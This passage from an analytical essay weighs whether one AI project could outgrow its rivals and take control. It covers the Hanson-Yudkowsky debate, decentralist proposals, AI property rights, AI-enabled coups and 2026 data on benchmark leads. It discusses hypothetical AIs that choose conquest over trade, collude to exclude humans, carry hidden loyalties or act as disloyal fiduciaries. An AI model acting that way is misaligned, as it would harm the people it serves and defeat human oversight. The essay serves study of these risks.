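| 1 year | 1.3 times | 1.06 times | 1.01 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.04 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 week | over 100,000 times | 20 times | 2 times |

A four-month delay hardly matters in an industrial economy that doubles every 15 years, but it could be decisive at the speeds Hanson himself forecast. His prediction that many owners would share in rapid growth therefore requires latecomers to catch up much faster than they do now. If growth and copying both become a hundred times faster, the gap between competitors stays the same. But competitors can't catch up with the leader if copying still takes months because people have to change jobs, read papers and build factories.

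The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which corresponds to *r* = 1. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. The leader reaches the shorter doublings first, so its lead widens even if the rival never falls further behind in time. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and the two gradually become more equal.

Several things can break this pattern. Leaks shorten *L*, whether through published papers, departing staff or competitors who study the product. Theft can shorten it much more, because someone who copies the whole AI gets all the improvements at once, though the thief still needs computers to run it. Trade spreads the benefits, since a company that rents out its AI also helps its customers and suppliers grow. Physical bottlenecks may lengthen *T* for everyone, for example if each improvement has to wait for new chips. A richer rival may also improve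 faster than the leader and overtake it.

The ratio also measures only the capability that is doubling. A program that is 16 times as good at designing software doesn't have 16 times as many soldiers, factories or customers.

### When does a lead become control?

A leading project can control the others only if it can use its advantage in a way they can't prevent or undo. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building one. Even with the bomb, inspecting and occupying such a huge country would have required more sacrifice than the United States was willing to make. An AI project might be in a similar position if its lead lay in mathematics or programming, but in a much stronger one if it could break into nearly every computer or build its own weapons.

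It also matters whether a leading project would be willing to use its lead. When Hanson suggested that people should worry about the "friendliness" of any competitor that dominated the rest, Yudkowsky objected that he didn't mean the word that way. He said a mind more powerful than all others could still be friendly if it didn't kill people or order them about. In "Total Tech Wars" and "Singletons Rule OK", both men returned to what a leader would do with its power, but their answers bear more on whether humans would be safe than on whether a leader would emerge.

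Even if a short lead isn't decisive, rivals may believe it is and act accordingly. Vinge expected a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which he thought would be much safer. In one of his 1998 scenarios, two states run military programs to create a superhuman mind, each convinced that the first to succeed will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the outcome depends on a few final hours, when both take very big risks. He thought this might be "a real extinction event".

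## Would a world of many AIs be safe for humans?

Even if Hanson was right that no AI project will outgrow the rest of the world, humans could still fare badly, because a balance of power protects those strong enough to be part of it, and humans may be too weak.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) gave the fullest decentralist answer in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, a paper for a colloquium on existential risk at the University of California, Los Angeles. Christine Peterson and Mark Miller had been arguing for the decentralist view since the 1980s, and Allison Duettmann became Foresight's president. The paper covers biological and nanotechnological weapons as well as AI, and presents its proposals as options for discussion rather than a finished strategy.

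### A superintelligence that wants nothing

Peterson and colleagues start from Miller and Drexler's civilisation in a box. They describe real civilisation as a superintelligence without a utility function, meaning that it doesn't try to maximise a single measure of how good outcomes are. They say it does have a tropism, biology's term for the way a plant grows towards light.

People trade voluntarily only when each expects to gain, so a society that runs mostly on consent should drift, with many mistakes, towards changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Economists call such changes "Pareto preferred". The paper therefore proposes to strengthen and defend this process. It expresses doubt that anyone could design a utility function that would serve people better, or get the world to adopt one.

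Peterson and colleagues also drew on the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that political philosophers spent centuries asking who should rule and made progress only when they asked whether there had to be a single ruler at all. They thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky had gone back to the old question, except that the two wanted to build the perfect dictator instead of finding one. Their alternative model was the US Constitution, whose drafters mainly wanted to avoid tyranny and accepted slow and quarrelsome government in order to do so.

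Having many AIs also avoids a very hard philosophical problem. Whoever builds a single all-powerful AI has to decide what humans want, or ought to want, before the machine starts work. If many AIs serve many owners, nobody has to decide that for everyone. An owner with foolish goals does limited damage as long as the others can resist.

But Popper's question has a good answer among humans partly because rulers need the people they rule, who can refuse to work, pay taxes or fight. According to the paper, civilisation has already survived a test with superintelligences, because corporations and states are superintelligences. That test was less demanding than it sounds, because corporations and states can outthink any individual but consist of humans and stop working without them. Even so, states fought two world wars.

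The Pareto argument also has a gap, because a sale can be voluntary for both sides and still hurt a third person through prices. If AI-run firms buy up the land around a town to build data centres, every seller may be happy, but a tenant who took no part in the sales pays higher rent. Economists normally tolerate such effects because the tenant can earn more in a richer economy, but she can't if nobody needs her work.

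### Decentralists who expected a hard takeoff

Peterson and colleagues were decentralists who trusted in many AIs without expecting a slow takeoff. They agreed with Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a slow takeoff would be safer but that a hard one was more likely. By a hard takeoff they meant that one AI would suddenly reach superintelligence first, take over, and pursue its own goals. They therefore accepted that the takeoff would probably be both fast and local, meaning confined to one AI.

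Bostrom wanted the builders of the first AI to give it the right goal before it took over. Peterson and colleagues replied that builders with that much control over the AI should use that control to prevent the takeover. In their view, the builders should release the new technology to many parties at once, as "non-coercive entities" that would serve different ends and check one another.

One part of this inference is sound. A team that could give an AI any goal could tell it to help others build equally powerful systems and then step back. "Don't take over" also seems like a less demanding goal than "do what is best for humanity", since it needs no theory of the good, so a team might manage to give an AI the first goal but not the second.

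Still, a team may be able to shape an AI's goals but not distribute power, or the reverse. Shaping goals is technical work on one system inside one organisation, while distributing power also requires recipients with enough computers to run the AI and a government that lets the team give it away. Carl Shulman, whom Hanson quoted in the 2008 debate, very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood what was at stake would fail to nationalise such a firm. Conversely, a team could publish its code without knowing how to give an AI any particular goal, which would distribute power among many copies that might all have the same wrong goal. The argument here depends heavily on the word "non-coercive", since an AI that reliably refrains from coercion already has a large part of what Yudkowsky meant by friendliness.

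Simultaneous release also depends on trust. Yudkowsky had considered a similar plan in 2008, in which the first state to run fast copies of human researchers would share the method with everyone. That state would have to trust that no partner was withholding a trick that made the partner's own copies ten times faster. With ten partners, each 95 per cent likely to be honest, the chance that all of them are honest is about 60 per cent.

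Whether one cheat is enough to ruin the plan depends on how further discoveries arrive. Yudkowsky distinguished three cases in a comment on Hanson's post "Total Tech Wars":

| How the technology develops | What happens if the leaders share | What happens if they don't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smoothly | Nobody dominates | Nobody dominates |
| Steeply, with gains that compound | The leader controls only a small part of progress | One participant pulls ahead and dominates |
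| With sudden cliffs, or in ways that are hard to share | Someone may still make the next discovery alone and be able to take over | The same |

Peterson and colleagues' plan makes a difference only in the second case. In the first it is unnecessary, and in the third it only delays the problem, because whoever makes the next big discovery faces the same temptation. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second case and AI in the third. Hanson had not yet seen an argument for putting AI in the third. But by accepting that a sudden local takeoff was likely, Peterson and colleagues had moved closer to the third case, where their plan works worst.

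They cite the founders of OpenAI, who shared their hope for a release to many parties and set up their laboratory in 2015 partly to spread AI widely. Sam Altman, one of the founders, thought it far more likely that a great many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor than that a single AI would become a billion times more powerful than anything else.

### What would the AIs gain by keeping the peace?

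Hanson's "Total Tech Wars" (2008) warned that people can describe any important technology as a war that one side must win, and that describing it this way can bring about such a war. If each side believes the other wants total victory, neither will share or trade. Most conflicts in modern societies take place within a system of peace and property, where the winners seldom harm the losers much. Hanson wanted AI firms to seek profits within that system and let themselves depend on one another.

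Yudkowsky answered with an example in which only an unfriendly AI has nanotechnology. It can share and trade, which is worth 10 units to it, or take over the universe, which is worth 1,000. He expected it to take over. Hanson replied that an AI that sees itself in a total war will of course fight, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly".

The figures are only illustrative, but they help to show what a balance of power has to achieve. Suppose an AI has rivals and loses everything if it attacks and fails. With conquest worth 1,000 and trade worth 10, it should trade only if its chance of victory is below 1 per cent, because 1 per cent of 1,000 is 10. If trade were worth 500, it should trade at any chance below 50 per cent. A world of many AIs is therefore safest when rivals can defeat an attacker and trade is worth nearly as much as conquest.

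Humans may have little to offer the AIs. If one AI attacked, the others would do most of the fighting. They would have a clear reason to defend themselves, but they would have a reason to defend humans only if they cared about humans, worked for them, or expected to be attacked next. An agreement that benefits all the AIs could exclude humans.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a later essay inviting work on worlds with many AIs, unintentionally shows how AIs might form a coalition that excludes humans. It describes programs that can read each other's code. Each could check in advance what the other would do, so they could make deals that mutual suspicion would otherwise prevent. The essay offers such programs as a hopeful way for people to escape situations in which everyone's self-interest hurts everyone. But AIs couldn't check a human in this way, so they could trust one another more than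 they could trust any person, which would make a coalition without humans easier to form.

The essay's remedy is the AI fiduciary, a personal AI that finds partners, negotiates and signs agreements on its owner's behalf. This would help a great deal if the fiduciary were loyal. Peterson and colleagues list six ways to keep any agent loyal, whether an employee or a program: choose it carefully, inspect its workings, limit what it can do, explain the request clearly, reward cooperation and monitor the results. They expect a combination to work better than any single method, since each can cover another's weaknesses. Capability security can restrain even a very clever agent, but inspection and monitoring get harder as the agent gets cleverer, and rewards work only while the owner can still pay. A disloyal fiduciary would ruin one client, which is much less harm than a disloyal ruler of the world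 would do. But if everybody's fiduciary were a copy of the same model, they could all be disloyal at once.

### The case against even a stable balance

Yudkowsky would have objected to a world of many powers even if it never harmed the humans alive at the start. In *Singletons Rule OK*, his reply to Hanson, he called such a future "obviously abhorrent". If any agent can attack any other, they all spend huge resources on defence. Settlers race across space and use up resources as they go, a process Hanson had modelled and called "burning the cosmic commons". Those who put everything into spreading faster leave the most descendants, until few agents have time for anything but spreading.

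He also repeated the argument about a torturer with a sealed private world, which the Extropians had failed to answer. This time a commenter named Russell replied that no central power was needed, because a hundred concerned neighbours could make the torturer stop by pointing giant lasers at his star system.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody outside such a system can tell what is going on inside it. Russell thought a healthy society could demand a rough account of how its members used their resources, and that the torturer would need suppliers and contractors, who would leave a trace. Another commenter objected that if rescue takes a lot of resources, agents who never contribute to it will outbreed those who do. Russell answered that the rescuers could seize some of the torturer's property to replace what they had used. He added that space might fill up after too few generations for evolution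 to have much effect.

Russell's proposal improves on the earlier decentralist replies, but it gives up some privacy and independence because the neighbours need a shared standard of cruelty, a right to inspect and an agreement to act together. Bostrom counts a widely shared moral code, with provisions for spreading and defending it, as one kind of singleton. Russell said that if the word covered that much, people were already living under a singleton and nobody would object to keeping it. By then the two sides were partly arguing about how much shared law a world of many AIs could have before it counted as a singleton.

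One commenter still feared absolute power enough to prefer contending powers, even with many incidental casualties, to any singleton he could think of. He argued that contending powers would at least allow periods of freedom, whereas a tyrant who captured a singleton would never lose it. Another thought uncertainty about morality favoured a singleton, because it could dissolve itself if it found it had made a mistake, while nobody could recall a wave of colonists. This argument supports only singletons that want to correct their mistakes, since a bad one would not want to dissolve itself.

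*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a world of many AIs might be the lesser evil and deserves more study. It grants that such a world would spread dangerous biological and cyber weapons and face a constant risk of attempted takeovers. It weighs these dangers against those of one central power: values that nobody can change later, corrupt competition for the top position, a single point of failure, and the risk that rivals will attack before the power is complete.

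### When human work is worth little

Peterson and colleagues acknowledged an economic weakness in their case. They argued that civilisation serves people because people have skills or capital to offer in exchange. Once AI surpasses humans at every mental task, they expected human skills to have little or no value. People without capital would then have little or nothing to exchange, and would be excluded from the process that was supposed to protect them.

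Bostrom's 2014 book compared human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. Peaceful trade was enough to cause this decline. Tractors and lorries did the work more cheaply, and the horses' labour no longer covered the cost of feeding them. Economists often point out that workers can always find something to specialise in, even when a competitor is better at everything, but this doesn't guarantee them a living wage. If a machine can do a day's work for 50 cents, an employer has no reason to pay a person much more for the same result.

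Unlike horses, humans own property and vote. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these advantages may not last. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. In their scenario, as AI takes over those roles, each institution has less reason to respond to people, even without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in ability. These losses of influence also reinforce one another. For instance, firms that no longer need workers can use their money to influence a government that no longer needs those workers' taxes.

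This challenges the 2017 paper more directly than the fear of a takeover does. Peterson and colleagues credit civilisation's growth in a helpful direction to evolved institutions, which AI can join and strengthen. But if that direction came largely from the institutions' need for humans, it could change once they stopped needing them, even if every law stayed in place. It is hard to tell from history which explanation is right, because every society so far has needed human labour.

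### Giving everyone a piece of space

The paper's remedy is to ensure that people have capital before their labour loses its value. It revives Drexler's proposal for an "Inheritance Day", when everyone alive would receive an equal, permanent and tradeable share of the unclaimed resources in space. Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario had included a similar division of the solar system.

Peterson and colleagues preferred sharing out unclaimed resources in space to taxing existing owners, because nobody would have to give anything up and there would be less political opposition. Sharing them out only once would also avoid rewarding groups for having more children, and it would keep settlers from wasting effort racing to occupy each asteroid first. There is plenty to share, since even one galaxy out of 100 billion would give each living person about 50 star systems, by a calculation the paper takes from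 the investor Jaan Tallinn.

The paper relies on the Coase theorem, which holds that if ownership is clear and bargaining costs nothing, trade will move resources to whoever can use them best, whoever owned them at the start. But resources can end up being used efficiently even if their original owners got a bad price for them, and an AI buyer would know far better than a human seller what an asteroid was worth.

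To protect inexperienced owners, Peterson and colleagues would hold most of each share in trust and release it gradually. They admit that nobody has worked out what an equal share is, since people value different things. One possible method is "I cut, you choose", which is simple for two people but very complicated for billions. They also cite Poland after communism, where 27 million people received vouchers in funds that held stock in privatised companies.

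The paper does not discuss a problem with timing. If investors on Earth can double their money every month, they will pay very little for something that becomes useful much later. A claim that nobody can use until after ten doublings would sell today for about a thousandth of its later price, and one that nobody can use until after twenty would sell for about a millionth. People who needed money early would have to sell almost all their claims for very little. A trust could stop them from selling, but it would still have to support them in the meantime.

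Ordinary savings could help people who have them. Suppose someone has no wages and owns $10,000 in a fund that keeps pace with the economy. After the economy doubles ten times, the fund is worth $10.24 million. An owner who spends $1,000 a month becomes rich if the economy doubles monthly, but runs out of money within about a year and a half if it doubles yearly. If land prices rise as much as the fund, the $10 million buys no more land than the $10,000 did. Manufactured goods and services would probably be far cheaper, though, so the owner could still live very well.

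All of this assumes that the fund pays. The $10.24 million is an entry in a register, worth nothing if those in power stop honouring it. Even a 10 per cent chance of cancellation during each doubling would leave the claim with only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten.

### Why would an AI respect human property?

A person who can't work, fight or think as well as an AI depends completely on others to enforce her claim to property. Guive Assadi makes the most direct argument that others would enforce it. In *The case for AI property rights*, he argues that seizing property is unattractive even when it is easy, because every owner fears being next. He therefore wants the law to let AIs own property, so that they have something to lose if the system breaks down. He repeated the case on the AI risk podcast AXRP, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), arguing that AIs which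 rely on property would not rob or kill humans because doing so would undermine a system they value greatly.

The fear of being next is most plausible for an AI that expects newer models to overtake it. Like humans in this scenario, it would one day have savings but no useful skills, so it would benefit from a firm rule against robbing the obsolete. Something like this already protects pensioners, who own a lot and do little of the work. But pensioners are also protected because workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, and because pensioners vote.

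The argument fails if the strong can rob one group without threatening anybody else. In the nineteenth century the United States took vast areas of land from Native American nations, while property rights among its white citizens remained secure enough to support a booming economy. Those citizens did not conclude that they would be next, because everyone could tell the two groups apart. Humans and AIs would be at least as easy to tell apart. Assadi's mechanism would protect people better if human property were so thoroughly mixed with that of AIs, for example in the same funds and under the same contracts, that no one could cancel the human part alone.

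Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal from a legal perspective. They use formal models to argue that, under present law, humans and AIs will probably face a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting means permanently disabling or destroying the other side. They would give AIs the basic private rights that corporations have, including the rights to hold property and make contracts. An AI that can keep what it earns has more reason to cooperate, and contracts let each side commit to future dealings.

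Giving AIs rights may work well while AIs and humans each have something the other wants and courts can enforce judgments against both. It works less well later. AIs that own property can save and invest, and if they work better and spend less than humans, their share of wealth will grow. Humans will then have less to offer AIs, just as enforcing the bargain comes to depend more on AIs. Rights for AIs might therefore make the early period safer without settling whether the later one will be safe.

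Shulman had raised a related difficulty in 2008 about "ems", or uploaded humans. Ordinary humans could keep their wealth in an economy run by ems only if the ems were obedient and controllable, but whoever controlled an obedient population of ems could use it to create a singleton. His point applies to AIs too. If they are obedient enough to guard human savings, their controllers may be able to take over the world; otherwise, the savings depend on the AIs' goodwill or self-interest. Many independent controllers could check one another, but only if power were balanced among them, and the property system was supposed to help maintain that balance.

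### A trap and a monopoly of force

Peterson and colleagues wanted to enforce property law with a less centralised version of active shields, Drexler's automated defences against hostile machines. Many automatic watchers would monitor dangerous activity and one another. Humans would see the information only if it met criteria that everybody had agreed in advance. Anyone could inspect the design, and all the powers would switch the system on together.

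The paper's own precedent for this kind of surveillance is discouraging. William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, started a monitoring system called ThinThread, which kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later adopted a similar system without those protections. The case shows that engineers can build such safeguards but that an institution can still remove them.

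Switching the shields on together is harder still. Engineers could simulate the technology long before they could build it, so everyone would know what was coming. Whoever could build it first might attack. Each power would fear this and so have a reason to strike first, even if none wanted a war. Peterson and colleagues call this a "Hobbesian trap" and say they see no simple answer to it.

An invented example shows how the trap works. Suppose a shared defence is worth 100 to each power, a successful first strike is worth 60, and being struck first is worth nothing, so every power prefers the shared defence. With two powers, waiting is the better choice as long as each thinks the other has less than a 40 per cent chance of striking. With ten, all nine others must wait too, so waiting is better only if a power thinks each of them has less than about a 5.5 per cent chance of striking. Adding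 independent powers, which is supposed to make the world safer, therefore makes this problem worse.

The trap would also threaten the plan to release many AIs simultaneously, because each recipient would have to wait for the others. It threatens the one-system view at least as much, because rivals who believe that somebody is about to build an AI that will rule the world have a strong reason to attack first. Hanson told Yudkowsky that announcing a plan to build such an AI sounded like a declaration of total war. He said the announcement alone might cause a serious conflict in a world where new AIs could not easily take over. Yudkowsky protested that writing a program was not an act of war and that he had no wish to fight anyone.

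If the powers did escape the trap, the completed shield would have what the paper calls "an effective monopoly of force". It would enforce the rule that interactions must be voluntary and take immediate physical action against any watcher that malfunctioned. Miller has since stressed that spreading power around isn't enough. According to the description of his Foresight Institute talk, *Paperclips and Pyramids*, the solution lies in well-structured institutions, similar to the separation of powers. But a separation of powers divides a single government into parts rather than creating several governments.

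Yudkowsky had meanwhile described his own fallback in case AIs could not improve themselves quickly enough to take over. He would want uploaded humans to set up a constitutional operating system controlled by majority vote. This closely resembles the shield that Peterson and colleagues proposed nine years later. Both would ban coercion everywhere and otherwise leave people free to pursue their own ends. They differ over who can change the rules. Yudkowsky would put a majority in charge of the whole system, whereas Peterson and colleagues tried to avoid trusting any one institution.

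Both versions still need trustworthy AI. A shield against superhuman attackers needs AI watchers that can recognise a superhuman attack, and humans could not check the watchers' decisions in time. People would have to rely on the watchers to check one another, as Drexler proposed in 1986 for independently built AI systems.

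## Has any AI project pulled away from the others?

By late November 2026, no AI project had pulled away from the rest on any public measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together at the top, and the developers who let anyone download their models were some months behind. So far this looks more like Hanson's forecast than Yudkowsky's. But the leading companies report that AI now does a growing share of AI research, and Yudkowsky expected that to let one project pull away from its rivals.

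### How long does a lead last?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, and no later model has led for nearly as long. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks.

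The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times", which overstates the competition because the count is of models, and a model often loses its place to a newer one from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days from September 2024, then its o1 led for another 98, so one company was ahead for more than six months. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI also seems to have led from December 2025 until the count ended in June 2026, though at times by a fraction of a point. Epoch AI treats any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when it is smaller than the margin of error. If it counted companies instead of models and ignored tiny differences, there would be fewer changes and longer leads.

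The newest scores show how quickly a large gap can close. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points more than the previous record holder, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) noted in *The Epoch Brief* that the score was above the recent trend, but called it "just one data point". The record had risen from 150 to 174 in the fifteen months since OpenAI released GPT-5, or about 1.6 points a month, so five points is about three months of progress. But by 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched Fable 5.2 on the index, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*.

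OpenAI can't have done three months' work in eight days, so it must have had the new model nearly ready when Anthropic released its own. The gap between released models is therefore a poor guide to the gap between companies, and can overstate or understate it. A company that didn't release its best model could look level with its rivals while being well ahead of them.

Other rankings also put the three companies close together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by scoring 65 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has moved into second place, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon on 60.

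The ranking of models also depends on the subject. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra took the lead on Epoch AI's index, it set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from commercially valuable fields, including chip design, biology and AI self-improvement. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. A company whose AI had begun to improve itself rapidly would probably lead in most subjects, especially software, since much AI research is programming.

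### How far behind are the followers?

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with enough computers can run the models. In May 2026, Edwards and Emberson estimated in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the best of these models had been four months, or eight points on the index, behind the best closed ones since January. They also reported a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the average lag at three months and seven points, so there is little sign that open models are catching up.

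Some models also take longer than the average to catch up. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a score of 150, and the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 passed that score in April 2026, more than eight months later. Developers may tune their models to well-known tests, which would make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

Even so, powerful abilities are spreading within months. Bogaart and colleagues describe how Epoch AI's researchers gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 the security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to build attacks that could read files on a visitor's computer. It broke into six recent versions of the browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers couldn't repeat this with Chrome. They ran the experiment offline, but anyone can obtain the model. Decentralists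 wanted capability to spread so that no one could dominate, but the ability to attack ordinary computer users is spreading too.

Followers keep up partly by methods that Hanson would recognise, such as reading published research and hiring people who know how a rival works. They can also use distillation, training one model on the answers of another. This is much faster than rediscovering everything, and the leading companies are trying to stop it. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation when it released GPT-6.2. If such protections work, followers may fall further behind even if nobody's research slows down. Where capability doubles every four months, a four-month delay already leaves the leader twice as capable.

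### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Some abilities do seem to be doubling that fast. The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In estimates published in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the doubling time of such measures at about four months.

Rapid progress doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. Scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise faster in late 2024, when companies started training models to reason at length before answering. The computing capacity added each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Human researchers with a new method and far more computers would make faster progress even without AI's help.

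The most direct evidence about self-improvement comes from the companies that sell the AI systems. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own Claude models to rate the work. OpenAI has said that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI defined this level as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, so the researchers would still be in charge of the research.

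These reports describe how much AI contributes to the research, which is different from how much it speeds the research up. Anthropic found no sustained twofold speed-up, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (a document describing the model's abilities and risks). This is also a self-report, but a company trying to impress investors would be unlikely to invent it. Cunningham and others concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough for each AI to build a better one without depending on human researchers.

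AI could lead a quarter of the research without doubling its speed. If AI did a share *s* of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the research would go 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as before, or about 1.33 times as fast when *s* is a quarter.

| Share of research that AI does instantly | Speed of research |
| --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
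| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

At 26 per cent, research goes only about a third faster, because people still have to do the remaining 74 per cent. The calculation overstates the gain by assuming that AI takes no time and needs no supervision. It also ignores experiments, which take computers and time however clever the researcher is. But AI can also speed up the tasks that people still lead, so the real figure could be higher than the table suggests. Computer engineers call the formula Amdahl's law and use it to explain why speeding up part of a program often helps less than expected.

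The last few per cent may also be the hardest to automate. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. This is one small employer's judgement, but it comes from outside the companies that make the models, and it suggests that models with high test scores can still leave a lot for people to do.

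### Who can afford to compete?

About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Within the United States, only a few companies can raise the money to train a frontier model. Zvi reported in *AI #192* that Anthropic, for example, arranged a $63 billion debt deal to pay for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs.

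That deal is good evidence for Hanson's argument that an AI project would depend on outside suppliers. One of the leading companies relies on chips from another, Google, which sells its own models and relies on Broadcom to produce the chips. None of these firms could expand for long if the others refused to deal with it. But the deal also shows how expensive it has become to compete, which limits how many independent projects there can be.

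AI developers can follow the leader for less money than it takes to lead. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model with about a seventh of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though Epoch AI marks its GPT-5 estimate as speculative. V4-Pro came within a point of GPT-5's score, more than eight months later. Less wealthy developers can therefore keep competing, though usually some distance behind.

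A handful of companies compete to build frontier AI, most of them under one government. Miller and Drexler imagined a market of many owners with different purposes. Three or four American companies are a much weaker safeguard, because a president who took control of them all would control most frontier AI.

A group might also seize power without outgrowing the rest of the world, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who wanted to overthrow a government, or to stay in office illegally, have always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that can do their jobs would remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later buys. A small group could also keep the best AI for itself and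 use it to plan, persuade and hack.

Davidson and colleagues describe hypothetical routes to power. Their argument implies that a lead of even a few months might be dangerous, because a group planning a coup has to get ahead of its own country's courts, army and police, which adopt new technology much more slowly than a rival AI company does. Having several AI companies would help only if they refused to serve the same conspirators. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend rules that forbid AI systems from assisting a coup, audits that look for secret loyalties, and access to powerful AI for more than one institution. The last recommendation is close to what the decentralists wanted, though it addresses human misuse of AI more than the risk of AI turning on people.

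### How have the old forecasts done?

Yudkowsky and Hanson each made several separate forecasts, and neither man's did uniformly well.

| Forecast | Record by November 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky: a small team with a key insight could build the decisive AI | Wrong so far. The leaders are large companies with enormous budgets. |
| Yudkowsky: a few general methods matter more than many specialised ones | Mostly right |
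| Yudkowsky: an AI below human level would improve itself up to and past it | Wrong so far. People did most of the work, using more data and computers. |
| Hanson: AI would consist of many specialised parts from different builders | Mostly wrong. One model can write software, prove theorems and analyse contracts. |
| Hanson: leaks and suppliers would keep competitors close together | Right so far |
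| Hanson: uploaded human brains would come before human-level software | Looks wrong |
| Yudkowsky: sufficiently advanced AI would improve itself explosively | Untested |
| Hanson: the whole economy would move to a much faster rate of growth | Hasn't happened |

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, supports both men. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017, so a small team did produce an insight that transformed the field. But they published it, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Transformers also needed enormous amounts of human writing to learn from, which fits Hanson's view that intelligence depends on accumulating a great deal of detail. He was mistaken about how machines would acquire that detail, because models learned most of it from text using one general method, without anyone building a separate module for each subject.

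In a published online conversation in 2021, Yudkowsky conceded to Richard Ngo that he had missed this possibility. Ngo, an AI researcher, thought Yudkowsky's early writing had relied too heavily on self-improvement. Yudkowsky said he had concentrated on it because it was his most powerful answer to Hanson. He had overlooked that Hanson's objections might fail sooner "in a more boring way", when companies got results by training on thousands of chips. He still thought his arguments about self-improvement were correct but said that "other things were also true and those things happened first".

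Ngo answered that an argument can be correct about its own subject and still mislead if it assumes that nothing else will matter first. Yudkowsky accepted this but denied having said that AI would reach human-level generality through self-improvement. He said he had always meant that self-improvement would carry an AI much further once it was capable enough. That account fits some of his later arguments better than his original plan for a seed AI that would start below human level.

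The concession weakens Hanson's case on speed, as Yudkowsky said, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's own case that a single project would pull away from the others. Training on thousands of chips takes money, which several companies have. They buy their chips in public markets, where rivals can see roughly what they are doing, whereas a small laboratory could have kept an insight secret much more easily.

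Protein folding offers a more specific test. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a superhuman AI could get nanotechnology quickly by working out how proteins fold. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, largely solved the problem of predicting a single protein's shape, but nanotechnology of the kind Drexler described did not follow. Yudkowsky said in another 2021 conversation, which he and Christiano published, that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to begin replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape but had made little difference to the world. He blamed bureaucracy, saying that people could already design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting it approved.

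That may explain why new medicines still arrive slowly, but not the absence of molecular factories, since no regulator was holding back a finished design. Predicting the shape of a natural protein is only one step. An engineer also has to design new proteins that do a particular job and get many of them to work together as a machine. AlphaFold 2 learned from structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and nobody has a similar collection of working assemblers. Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that he was describing a superintelligence, which would take the remaining steps too. If so, predicting how proteins fold was not the main obstacle, and the forecast depends almost entirely on what a superintelligence could design without many experiments.

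AlphaFold is also an example of a lead that didn't last. DeepMind published the program and its predictions, and a university group had built a rival approaching its accuracy within a year.

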